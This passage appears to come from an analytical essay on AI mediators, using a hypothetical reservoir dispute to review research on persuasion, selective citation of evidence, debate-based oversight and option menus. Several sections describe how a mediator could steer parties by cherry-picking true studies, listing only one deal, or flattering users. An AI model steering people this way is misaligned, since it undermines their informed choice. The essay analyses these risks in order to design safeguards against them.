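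Even if a mediator makes only accurate claims, whether its influence is legitimate depends on why a larger number of claims persuades people, which the 2026 experiments did not settle. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener. In both cases, people are learning from evidence in an ordinary way. But they may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that a case is strong, without weighing them. Thirty true claims could then bypass a council's judgment just as thirty false ones would. Checking each claim would not prevent this, or stop the mediator from choosing only the true claims that favour one deal.

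### Models that nobody told to persuade

All the chatbots discussed so far had instructions to change someone's mind. A mediator doesn't need such instructions, and its designer could leave them out. Two studies examined what models do without them.

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between five AI models and users simulated by a language model. The conversations began with Reddit questions about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. In the main version, the researchers told the AI only to write the next response in the conversation. In a second version, they told it to convince the user that its answer was correct. Another model then labeled the persuasive techniques in each response.

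Of 7,657 AI responses to Reddit posts, written without any instruction to persuade, 7,654 contained at least one persuasion technique. The label "logical appeal" applied to 69% of them. Only 63% of human comments on the same posts contained any technique.

Much of the high figure for the AI models probably reflects a broad definition of persuasion. One of the researchers' examples for the labelling model counts an explanation of how nicotine patches work as a logical appeal. By that standard, a mediator could hardly explain anything without persuading. The labels were also unreliable, since human experts confirmed only about 58% of them in a test. Because the users were simulated, the study counts persuasion techniques and doesn't measure whether anybody changed their mind.

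The comparison between the two instructions is more useful, since the same loose labels apply to both. When told to persuade, the models used framing more often (up 18 percentage points), while prompts to reflect fell from about 21% of responses to under 4%. Facilitative mediators use such prompts all the time, for example by asking people what makes them think about quitting smoking now. Leaving out the instruction to persuade therefore seems to change how a model talks, though it still explains and argues.

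*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured the opinions of real people. The researchers had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six AI models. A quarter of the participants talked about travel and served as the control group, while the rest discussed topics that covered 65 policy proposals, such as changes to taxes, voting and the rules for chatbots. The researchers gave the models minimal instructions to act as discussion partners, neither telling them to persuade nor barring them from taking sides, so the experiment does not test a mediator that is banned from advocacy.

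About 44% of people who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the general political questions and 1.30 points on those about AI. Some of that movement is noise, because people seldom give exactly the same answer twice. Hewitt and colleagues describe the shifts as modest compared with those in experiments where the models were instructed to persuade.

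To judge whether this influence was good or bad, they compared it with deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses the proposals in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and then answers the same questions again. The AI conversations tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had, while the travel conversations did not. The researchers treat this as a first sign that the influence was desirable. They acknowledge that two processes can move opinion the same way for different reasons, and that experts choose what goes into a poll's briefing material.

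The polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by 0.31 points on average, but the AI conversations did not. Hewitt and his co-authors suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. Another possible reason is that poll participants met people who disagreed with them, while each participant in the experiment talked to a model alone. The difference matters for mediation because the mayors of the two towns could each talk privately with such a model, change their minds, and still be as far apart as before.

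## Cited evidence and the power to select it

A designer who worries about persuasive conversation can remove the conversation and leave only the evidence. In the reservoir dispute, town B's council wants to know whether the new pipeline would be safe. An evidence-only mediator answers with a short list of studies, each with a quotation and a link, and adds no comment. To make the list, it searches for sources, selects some, quotes a passage from each, links each passage to a claim and checks the result. Anyone can check the quotations and links, but the selection is much harder to check because a reader can't see what the mediator left out.

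### From a question to a quotation

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, DeepMind's GopherCite. It passed the user's question to Google Search. A language model then read the top results one at a time and wrote many candidate answers, each with a supporting quotation. A second model, trained on people's ratings, scored the candidates, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one.

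Invented quotations were the easiest problem to solve. After some initial training, the largest model quoted word for word about 75% of the time. The researchers then restricted its output so that quotations could contain only text from the source. Human raters found that the answers were reasonable replies and supported by their quotations for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. When GopherCite did not answer the third of the questions for which its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

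A supported answer can still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Its answer to a question about what drinking Red Bull gives you was "wings", supported by an accurate quotation from a page about the company's slogan. Its answer that firemen burn houses containing controversial books was supported by an accurate quotation from a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

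TruthfulQA's questions are designed to draw out false answers, so these figures overstate the problem for ordinary questions, and today's models would probably answer the one about Red Bull correctly. But part of the problem doesn't depend on how capable the model is. Menick and colleagues point out that if no web page states that Red Bull can't make people grow wings, a system that must quote a source has nothing to quote for the true answer. For town B, the most important fact might be that nobody has tested this type of pipe in an earthquake, but an evidence-only mediator can't report that if no document mentions it.

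GopherCite also wrote its answer before the supporting quotation, and the researchers did not try to ensure that the quotation reflected the model's reason for the answer. A mediator built this way could reach a conclusion first and then select evidence to support it.

The table lists some errors that can occur along the way and what it takes to find them.

| Step | Possible error | What would reveal it |
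|---|---|---|
| Search | The query favours one answer, such as "pipeline failures" | Running other queries |
| Select | Unfavourable studies are missing | A separate search for all the studies |
| Select | Favourable studies come first | Comparing the order with a rule announced beforehand |
| Quote | The source doesn't exist, or the wording is wrong | Software that compares the quotation with the source |
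| Quote | The next sentence limits or withdraws the point | Reading the page around the quotation |
| Link | The quotation doesn't support the claim | Reading the two together |

A reader can find errors in quoting and linking by opening every link, but has to search beyond the list to find relevant evidence the mediator left out. The order of the list can have the same effect as omission. If the mediator lists ten studies with the favourable ones first, a councillor who stops after three has seen no more than if the other seven were missing.

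### Whether people check

Most people don't open the links a chatbot cites. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot questions and rate their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to relevant web pages, while others got pages picked at random from those found for other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, although relevant ones raised it more, and five citations raised it no more than one did.

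Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.77%), and just moving the mouse over a citation to see the web address counted as checking. Checked answers with random citations got an average rating of 7.55, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Checking may remove the unearned trust, but people who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to check it.

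*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), a larger experiment with 4,927 Americans, found that reference links made people trust AI search results more, and that invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of people's choices between answers from AI search systems, similarly found that irrelevant citations raised an answer's appeal about as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29).

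Experts seem to be harder to impress. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers compare AI answers to scientific questions, clearly preferred citations that were relevant and matched the claims. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 of these comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one with more varied sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. These judges had access to the sources and knew how to read them. A town council with an engineer on staff might judge citations as well as they did, while a council without one might behave more like the public. Even so, a council about to spend millions has better reasons to check the sources than a paid survey participant.

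### Three studies out of ten

Suppose there are ten independent studies of whether the pipeline is safe, and each has a 0.6 probability of reaching the correct conclusion. A favourable study is 1.5 times as likely if the pipeline is safe as if it isn't (0.6 divided by 0.4). The council initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the pipeline is safe, or odds of 1 to 1. The mediator shows it three genuine favourable studies.

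A trusting councillor assumes there is no other evidence. She multiplies the odds by 1.5 three times, gets 3.375 to 1, and concludes that there is a 77% probability that the pipeline is safe.

A wary councillor knows that there are ten studies and that the mediator shows three favourable ones whenever it can. He therefore learns from the list only that at least three of the ten were favourable, which happens 98.8% of the time if the pipeline is safe and 83.3% of the time if it isn't. The list is almost no evidence that the pipeline is safe, since it puts the odds of that at only 1.19 to 1, or 54%.

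| What the council sees | What it assumes | Chance that the pipeline is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Three favourable studies | There are no others | 77% |
| Three favourable studies | The mediator shows three favourable studies out of ten whenever it can | 54% |
| Three favourable studies | The mediator shows every favourable study out of ten, so the other seven are unfavourable | 16% |
| Five favourable and five unfavourable studies | The mediator shows everything | 50% |

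If the full record is five against five, the trusting councillor is 27 points too confident, and everything she read was true.

This complicates the idea of making a mediator less persuasive by limiting its claims, because a short list leaves more room for selection. If the mediator had to show five favourable studies to make its case, the wary councillor would reach 69%, because an unsafe pipeline gets five or more favourable studies only 37% of the time, compared with 83% for a safe one. His estimate would be too high for this record but right on average, while the trusting councillor would reach 88%. A longer list is therefore more useful to readers who allow for selection, but it also further misleads those who don't.

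Adding the field "favourable: 5 of 10" would help both of them more than making the list longer or shorter. It would bring both to 50%, provided the studies are equally reliable and someone other than the mediator has confirmed the count.

### When scepticism forces disclosure

In theory, sceptical readers can force a mediator to reveal everything. Economists trace this argument to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. Suppose the mediator can show as many of ten studies as it likes, and the council knows the total and treats every missing study as unfavourable. If five studies are favourable and the mediator shows only three of them, the council drops to 16%, so the mediator does better to show all five. The council then infers that the other five are unfavourable and arrives at 50%, as if it had read them too.

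The argument is known as unravelling because it starts with the best case and works down. A mediator with ten favourable studies shows all ten so that the council won't think it has only nine. A mediator with nine then has the same reason to show all nine, and so on, until the council can infer that any missing study is unfavourable.

This fails if the council doesn't know how many studies exist, because a mediator that shows three may have found only three. Dye's 1985 model, in which a sender may have no evidence at all, was the first of several to explain concealment by this kind of doubt. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) examines the case where readers can't tell how much data the sender saw. The sender's best strategy is roughly to make a possibly inflated claim and back it with evidence in the proportions expected if the claim were true.

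A mediator could do the same with the pipeline. If it found twenty studies, ten on each side, it could show six favourable and four unfavourable ones. That is the mix to expect from ten studies of a safe pipeline, and it would bring a trusting reader to 69%. So a list that includes unfavourable studies isn't necessarily a fair sample. But not every model predicts this behaviour. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) contrasts its findings with a model in which senders reveal bad news to imitate a better record.

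Unravelling also fails if the mediator has more studies than the form has room for. If the form has three fields, a mediator with three favourable studies produces the same list as one with ten. Fixed fields can therefore hide the mediator's selection, even though they are meant to limit its influence.

Finally, readers may be too trusting when evidence is left out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders had left out, at least without repeated feedback.

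Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, separated hiding evidence from choosing which evidence to show, in an experiment with 414 students in New York. One player, the sender, knew whether an urn was red or yellow and saw between one and 50 lettered balls drawn from it. The sender could show one or three balls, depending on the version of the experiment, to a receiver, who then guessed how likely the urn was to be red. The higher the guess, the more the sender earned. Balls marked A made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one.

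When senders had no more balls than they could show, they hid about a third of them. When they had ten or 50, they showed nearly as many as they could, mostly their best. Receivers who saw a single A put the chance of red at 82% if it was the only ball drawn, and at 64% if the sender had picked it from 50. A yellow urn produces at least one A in 50 draws 99.5% of the time, so if every sender had shown the best ball, an A would have been almost no evidence for red. It was slightly better evidence than that because a minority of senders avoided showing misleading balls. Receivers still allowed too little for selection, and in this version they overestimated the chance of red by an average of 10 points.

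Receivers could learn less when the sender had more evidence to choose from. When the sender could show up to three balls, the correlation between the urn's true colour and the receivers' guesses was 0.59 if the sender had exactly three, 0.62 with ten, and 0.15 with 50. A mediator that searches the whole web is most like the sender with 50. Requiring it to fill in every field would do little to help, because senders with many balls to choose from already filled at least 95% of the space. Farina and colleagues conclude that mandatory disclosure in general does little to help when evidence is plentiful.

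*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) shows that selection can make evidence more informative to readers who expect it, if the errors in the data follow certain distributions, including the normal one. For example, the highest of ten water readings varies less from one set of ten to the next than a single reading does. A council can subtract the expected exaggeration and get a more precise estimate than it would from one random reading, but only if it knows that the mediator chose the highest of ten.

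### Choosing what to investigate

A mediator that decides what to investigate can steer even a council that sees all the results. Kamenica and Gentzkow analysed this kind of influence in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). Suppose the council will approve the pipeline only if it is at least 75% sure the pipeline is safe. The council starts out 50% sure, so a perfectly accurate test would lead to approval half the time.

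The mediator instead commissions a lenient test, which a safe pipeline always passes and an unsafe one passes a third of the time. After a pass, the pipeline is exactly 75% likely to be safe, and the council approves. Two-thirds of all cases pass, so the mediator has raised the chance of approval from 50% to 67%. It has hidden nothing, and the council knows how lenient the test is and reasons correctly about the result.

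The council's best defence is to demand a stricter test before it decides, which requires someone who can tell a lenient test from a strict one. The council also needs to know about every test that was run. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models a sender whose first experiment and its outcome are public, but who can run further experiments that the receiver learns about only if the sender reveals them. If the mediator secretly ran the lenient test five times, with independent results, an unsafe pipeline would have an 87% chance of passing at least once.

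### Evidence from both sides

One safeguard is to let each town nominate studies instead of the mediator. Town A submits the five favourable ones, town B submits the five unfavourable ones, and together they reproduce the full record. This works if both towns can find the studies. If B is small, has no engineers, and finds only two of its five, a reader who counts the studies arrives at 77% again.

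Equal quotas prevent one side from filling the list but can create false balance, making a lopsided record look evenly split. If nine of the ten studies are favourable, the chance that the pipeline is safe is 96% given the full record, but a reader shown one study from each side would put it at 50%. Mohseni and colleagues (2022) showed in a model that this kind of balance can mislead people who don't correct for it.

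Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, propose a way to treat the sides equally without distorting the record. Their example uses the bare numbers 9 and 4, which could stand for estimates of the pipeline's cost in millions of dollars. A fifth of the estimates are $9 million and the rest are $4 million, so the true average is $5 million. Town B wants the cost to look high and town A wants it to look low. If each town shows the same number of estimates, B shows only $9 million estimates and A shows only $4 million estimates, so the displayed average is $6.5 million.

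Suppose instead that each town gets 50 slots, each assigned a particular estimate before anyone knows the figures. A town may leave a slot empty but may not put a different estimate in it. Town B will fill about ten of its slots, because only a fifth of its estimates are nines, and town A will fill about 40. The 50 estimates shown then average $5 million. This result is accurate because the towns had the same number of slots but filled different numbers of them. If they could fill their empty slots with estimates they preferred, the average would go back to $6.5 million.

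This theoretical result assumes that readers simply average what they see and that both towns draw on the same kind of evidence. The slots must also be assigned before the results exist, which is feasible for new cost estimates that the towns commission together but not for ten safety studies already in print.

For published studies, the mediator can announce a search rule before it searches. The rule would specify the databases, search terms, dates, grounds for leaving a study out and order of display, and either town could repeat the search to check the list. If five of the ten studies favoured each side, a rule that picked three at random would pick three favouring a given side only one time in twelve. A search rule can't make up for studies that haven't been done. A mediator could also cheat by trying several rules in private and choosing which to announce based on their results, so the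 towns should agree on the rule before anyone runs it.

Another option is to let each side question the other about what it has withheld. Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a court case in which each party gathers evidence, chooses what to disclose, and may then try to persuade the court that its opponent withheld something relevant. In their model, this questioning made the court's decisions worse without appropriate safeguards. Questioning would also bring argument back into a mediation process designed to do without it.

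### Opposing selectors with verified quotes

The GopherCite researchers suggested a different check on cherry-picking, in which a second AI system looks for quotations against the claim. Researchers have tested versions of this idea, called debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people argue for opposite answers to a question about a story. The debaters could quote from the story, which the judge could not read. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

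*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and added a tool that marked quotations as verified if they matched the text. Human judges reached 88% accuracy and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they had neither the debate nor the story.

Under the researchers' first instructions, the AI judge gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones, despite the verification mark. It gave the unverified ones less weight only after the researchers explained the system clearly and told it to treat the difference as important. This doesn't show that human readers need the same help, but the experiments on citations give little reason to expect that a council would understand a green tick without an explanation.

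Later work has narrowed the claim. Kenton and colleagues, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), found that AI judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for either side. The judges also did better with debate than when answering alone if the debaters had a text the judges lacked, but on other tasks this comparison gave mixed results. A council that hasn't read the pipeline studies is in the same position as the judges who lacked the text, which is encouraging.

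The comparison is limited because the debaters wrote arguments as well as quoting, so the experiments don't show what two opposing sets of quotations would achieve alone. Every question also had a correct answer, and all the evidence was in one text. Whether the pipeline is safe is roughly that kind of question, but who should pay for it isn't, and two opposing selectors could supply accurate quotations about it indefinitely without settling it.

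### Evidence without a recommendation

The nearest existing design to an evidence-only mediator is "evaluative AI", which Miller proposed in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). An ordinary decision aid recommends an answer and may explain it. Evaluative AI instead lets the user pick a hypothesis and gives evidence for and against it. The system may also suggest hypotheses or filter out unlikely ones, but the user decides which to explore. A council could ask for the evidence for and against "the pipeline is safe", and then for and against "the pipeline will cost less than trucking in water".

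*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested the idea in two experiments, using a method called weight of evidence. In its standard form, the weight of a piece of evidence is the logarithm of how many times as likely that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Each favourable pipeline study would add about 0.41 (the natural logarithm of 1.5) and each unfavourable one would subtract the same amount, so five favourable and five unfavourable studies would add up to zero.

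People who got evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions than those who got a recommendation. They were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but slightly more likely to disregard it when it was right. They also relied more on the evidence and less on what they already knew, so the design may reduce deference to the AI's conclusion while increasing dependence on its choice of evidence. The weights can steer people as well. Giving one study a weight of 0.8 and another 0.2 would amount to recommending that the council believe the first over the second, even if the mediator made no argument for it.

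A later study, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), found no significant improvement in people's decisions. Its system showed the evidence for and against an option only when the user asked for it, and people made limited use of it. An evidence-only mediator built this way might have little influence because few people open the evidence. People would read more of it if the mediator showed some by default, but the designer would then have to decide which studies the council sees without asking.

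## Option menus and the power to choose what is listed

An option menu is a list of possible agreements from which the parties choose. It can bring them closer to a settlement than evidence alone, because they can sign what is on the list. The mediator decides which agreements the parties see, as it does with evidence when it lists studies, so it can steer them without saying anything in favour of a deal.

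### How a mediator builds a menu

The mediator starts by finding out what each party cares about. People find it hard to score every possible outcome. In a test with 48 people, Chalamish and Kraus (2010), in *AutoMed*, found that ranking the issues, and the possible answers on each issue, was easier and much faster than assigning numbers. But a ranking holds less information. It records that town A prefers deal P to deal Q, but not by how much. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) describes a mediator that alternates between asking questions and searching for better deals, so that the parties don't have to supply all their preferences at the start.

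A language model can also infer priorities from a conversation. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, 38 students prepared for the quarrel between roommates by talking for eight to ten minutes with the AI system or a professional mediator. The system's estimates of what the students wanted had an average error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the professionals. But 37% of its messages affirmed what the student had said, about twice the professionals' rate. After the conversation, students who had talked with the system rated the disputed issues slightly more important than before (up 0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who had talked with a professional rated them less important (down 0.36). The groups had only about 20 people each, so the difference may not be real. If it is, asking about priorities can change them, and a person who thinks every issue is important has less to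 trade. New instructions later cut the system's rate of affirmation to 17%.

Next, the mediator looks for issues that the parties value differently. In the dispute from *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, a buyer and a seller disagree about a basketball jersey and have posted bad reviews of each other. The buyer put 57 of its 100 points on getting a refund and 14 on keeping its review online. The sellers, on average, put 39 on refusing the refund and 30 on getting the buyer's review removed. If the seller pays the refund and the buyer removes the review, they get a combined 87 points on these issues, compared with 53 if the seller keeps the money and the review stays online. The trade adds 34 points overall, although the seller gets nine fewer.

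*Facilitating Better Negotiation Solutions using AniMed* (Lin, Gev and Kraus, 2011) automates this search by comparing the parties' rankings. In the paper's example, one side ranks issue 1 at 1 and issue 5 at 5, while the other ranks them at 4 and 1. No other pair of the five issues has such opposite rankings, so AniMed would search this pair first for a trade.

The mediator then combines the trades into complete deals and discards any that are dominated, meaning that another deal is better for both sides. For the reservoir, Q gives each town 55 points and S gives each town 45, so the mediator discards S. It keeps P, Q and R because moving from one to another would make one town worse off. Economists call such deals Pareto-optimal. AniMed also drops any deal that would give a party more than it asked for in its latest offer. This keeps the suggestions close to what the parties are discussing,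 but a town that opens with a modest offer limits what the mediator will propose for it.

AutoMed comes close to a restricted mediator. It can send only complete deals made up of fixed values, and the parties can accept or reject them. In an experiment with 82 people, every negotiation it mediated ended in agreement, while some without a mediator ran out of time or ended when one side quit. The mediated negotiations were also faster and left people more satisfied. So a menu can help people settle even when the mediator makes no arguments, at least in a simulated dispute where some deal is better for both sides than none. Chalamish and Kraus compared AutoMed with no mediator, so they didn't show whether a mediator that argued would have done better.

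In experiments with more than 100 people, AniMed later produced better results for both sides than AutoMed or no mediator. Unlike AutoMed, it could propose partial deals, spoke through an animated face, and added a short message that the parties could score higher by making the trade. Because AniMed combined these changes, the message's contribution is unknown. AniMed also filled the whole screen with each proposal so that people couldn't ignore it. A ban on argument would remove the message but still allow the mediator to take over the screen.

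### A live test with human sellers

The jersey experiment is the most detailed test so far of an AI mediator that suggests trades. The researchers recruited 164 Americans to play the seller and had GPT-4o play the buyer. An AI mediator joined 55 of the disputes and a novice human mediator joined 50, while 59 had no mediator. Sellers could earn up to $3 extra for getting what they had said they wanted, and nothing extra if the talks failed. Both kinds of mediator could see how the two sides had divided their points. After each message from the buyer or seller, a small model rated the need to step in from one to ten, and a larger model wrote a message if the rating was above seven.

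The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the novices. One of its messages offered the parties two options. Under option A, the buyer would apologise briefly and the seller would remove or update its review and give a 20% store credit. Under option B, the buyer would return the jersey for a full refund and pay the shipping, and both would post neutral updates. A novice, by contrast, told the parties that both would have to make some compromises.

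The researchers measured how much room there was for trades by subtracting the cosine similarity of the two sides' point allocations from one. The result is 0 if both sides divide their points in the same proportions and 1 if they care about entirely different issues. Based on the published averages, a seller with typical priorities would score about 0.08 against this buyer, while one who cared only about the buyer's review would score 0.77.

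In disputes with more room for trades, the AI mediator's advantage over the novices was less clear for buyers (β = 0.27, p = .16) than for sellers. For the two sides' combined points, it fell just short of statistical significance (β = 0.37, p = .056). Failed talks counted as zero points, so these gains could come from better deals, fewer failures or both. The analysis left out disputes without a mediator, so it doesn't show that the AI mediator created more value than no mediator would have.

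The evidence that the AI mediator calmed people is stronger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 before its messages to 0.18 after them, but did not fall significantly after the novices' messages. For the unmediated disputes, the researchers had a model mark the points where it would have stepped in, and the sellers did not calm down significantly there either. That makes it less likely that the sellers were calming down on their own. But a language model scored the emotions, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's for anger (r = 0.58) and hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03).

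The talks failed in 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator, 54% of those with no mediator and 58% of those with a novice. Chance could easily produce differences this large (p = .53). Because the groups were small, the standard range of estimates for the AI mediator's effect, compared with no mediator, runs from 25 percentage points fewer failures to 11 more. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether suggesting trades leads to more agreements.

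The study also can't isolate the effect of a menu, because the AI mediator could write anything. Its average message served about three purposes, such as clarifying a point, acknowledging what someone had said and proposing a trade, while the novices' messages served about one. The novices were online workers rather than trained mediators, and the buyer was software, which may react to proposals differently from an angry customer. The priorities sellers stated before the dispute correlated only moderately (0.58) with those they stated afterwards, so a menu built from the first set could be out of date by the time the parties choose.

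In other experiments, onlookers judged mediators' messages. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, by Hale, Kim and colleagues, 71 of 106 raters preferred a language model's intervention in the jersey dispute to a novice's. In *Robots in the Middle*, which used 50 written disputes, Tan, Westermann and colleagues found that raters marked down human messages that proposed very specific solutions or said who was at fault. Menus also consist of specific solutions, but the raters may have objected to verdicts rather than to specificity. One of the messages they marked down told a person that he must delete a picture because keeping it was illegal, whereas a menu of two deals leaves the choice to the parties.

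### Removing the options from a simulation

Only one available experiment removes the step in which the mediator comes up with a solution, and its disputants are language models. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, built simulations from 330 real Chinese civil disputes. The simulated mediation has five stages: a briefing, opening statements, option generation, bargaining and closure. In the option stage, the mediator is given the case facts and must produce the points in dispute, the relevant law and a preliminary solution.

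In a sample of 100 cases, all parties accepted the final solution 92% of the time with the full process and 84% of the time without option generation. The researchers marked none of the changes from removing option generation as statistically significant. Removing the opening statements lowered acceptance to 87%, and removing the closing stage lowered it to 61%.

The eight-point drop, if real, measures only the effect of removing one early proposal. The mediator did not produce a menu, and without the early stage it could still suggest terms during bargaining and had to write a final solution. The result also depends on which language model plays the parties. In the default setting, the success rate was 82% with one model and 71% with another, a bigger difference than the drop from removing the early proposal. When the researchers told every party to compete, acceptance fell from 92% to 8%.

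Chen and colleagues checked how realistic the simulations were. Legal experts compared 20 of them with versions that other experts had reconstructed by hand, and on most of the 18 aspects they usually saw no difference. That supports the claim that the simulated disputes read like real ones, but it doesn't show that real tenants would accept the same offers as simulated tenants, who have no money at stake. A simulation like this can help researchers choose which stages to test on people and can reveal large effects that persist across models, but designers can't use it to estimate how many more agreements a menu would produce.

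### Thirty points without a word of argument

In the reservoir dispute, the mediator can shift 30 points from one town to the other by choosing which deal to list. If it offers only deal P, with no deal as the alternative, town A would get 70 points instead of 30 and town B would get 40 instead of 30, so both accept. If it offers only deal R, A would get 40 and B would get 70, and again both accept.

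The mediator hasn't argued for anything or made a false statement about either deal, and both towns are better off than they were. Whether this counts as manipulation depends partly on what the towns believe about the list. If the mediator lets them think P is the only workable deal, it has misled them. If it tells them P is one of several, town B can at least ask to see the others.

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed the same kind of power in public spending. An official proposes a budget, and voters can only approve it or fall back on a fixed alternative. The worse the alternative, the further the official can move the budget from what voters would have chosen. Town B would likewise accept a worse deal if its no-deal outcome were worse. It would refuse P if that outcome were worth 45 points, but would accept a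 deal worth 11 if it were worth 10. A mediator that favours A could therefore list only P and cite studies that make a summer without an agreement look terrible.

The towns can protect themselves by improving the fallback. Suppose they first sign S as a temporary arrangement, which gives each of them 45 points until they agree on something better. B would then refuse P, A would refuse R, and only Q could replace S. The mediator was right to drop S from a list of final settlements, because it is a poor one, but it is a good fallback while the towns negotiate.

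Parties to a mediation can usually amend a proposal, unlike Romer and Rosenthal's voters. The mayor of town B, for example, can reject P and ask for Q. The mediator has the most power over the outcome when its format prevents such counterproposals, as in the fibre-optic fee dispute, where the lawyers could answer the emails only with "Accept" or "Reject".

### Majority votes and unanimous consent

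Political scientists have found that controlling the order of votes gives even greater power. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an example in which three voters choose among four policies by majority.

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | z, w, x, y |
| 2 | x, y, z, w |
| 3 | y, z, w, x |

Suppose policy z is in force and the person who sets the agenda wants w. She first proposes y, which voters 2 and 3 prefer to z. Then she proposes x, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to y, and finally w, which voters 1 and 3 prefer to x. Each proposal wins a majority, yet all three voters prefer z to w. McKelvey showed in 1976 that an agenda setter can often lead voters to any outcome in this way if they consider only the current vote.

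Later researchers found that voters who think ahead limit this power when the agenda is fixed in advance. Ali and colleagues show that it returns if the agenda setter can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. With enough rounds, she always gets her favourite policy, provided that for every other policy, she and a majority both prefer some alternative to it.

Most of this doesn't carry over to mediation, because every party can refuse. No sequence of proposals could lead the three voters from z to w if each step needed everyone's consent. In the reservoir dispute, once the towns have agreed on Q, the mediator can't move them to P, because B would lose 15 points. Ali and colleagues also find that adding side payments to any dispute gives the agenda setter full control, but only under voting rules that give nobody a veto. When both towns have to agree, the mediator's power lies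 mainly in the first step away from no deal.

Majority voting can still matter within one of the parties. Town B is a single party to the mediation, but its council decides by vote. If the mediator sends the council a series of proposals, it may be able to exploit the councillors' disagreements even though it can't do so between the towns. The same applies to any large group that approves a settlement by majority. The agenda setter's control also depends on a known last round. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work in which the chance to reopen a decision indefinitely severely limited her power, and they point out that she gains from inventing a deadline. The parties should therefore set the deadline themselves or take it from the court.

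### Order, defaults and decoys

Even when a list includes every deal, its layout can influence which one the parties choose. Most of the evidence comes from voters, readers and shoppers, who have less at stake than a town council and no opponent to bargain with.

California randomizes the order of candidates' names on its ballots. Ho and Imai (2008) used this in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* to show that being listed first helped all kinds of candidates in primaries and may have changed the winner in about 9% of those races. In general elections, it made a significant difference only for minor-party candidates and in nonpartisan races. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) studied a weekly email that lists new economics papers in an effectively random order. The paper at the top was about 30% more likely to be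 viewed, downloaded and cited. Both results suggest that order matters most to people without a strong reason to choose something else. The order of a mediator's list may therefore influence a councillor who first opens it on the night of the vote more than a mayor who has fought over water for a year.

The mediator's own model may have the same weakness. In *Robots in the Middle*, the language model picked from a numbered list of 13 ways to intervene, and two of the three it chose most often were the first two on the list. Tan and colleagues mention earlier findings that the order of options affects such models, though the human participants also tended to choose options near the top. Shuffling the final menu would not correct this if the model had already picked the deals from a longer list in a fixed order.

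A default is the option that takes effect unless someone chooses another, such as a box that is already ticked. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people in an online experiment whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. In *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies and found an average effect of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, though effects varied widely. The true average may be smaller, since Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a larger collection of studies on many kinds of nudges, including defaults, and found no clear overall effect after correcting for the tendency to publish only successful experiments. A mediator can easily avoid this influence by leaving every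 box unticked.

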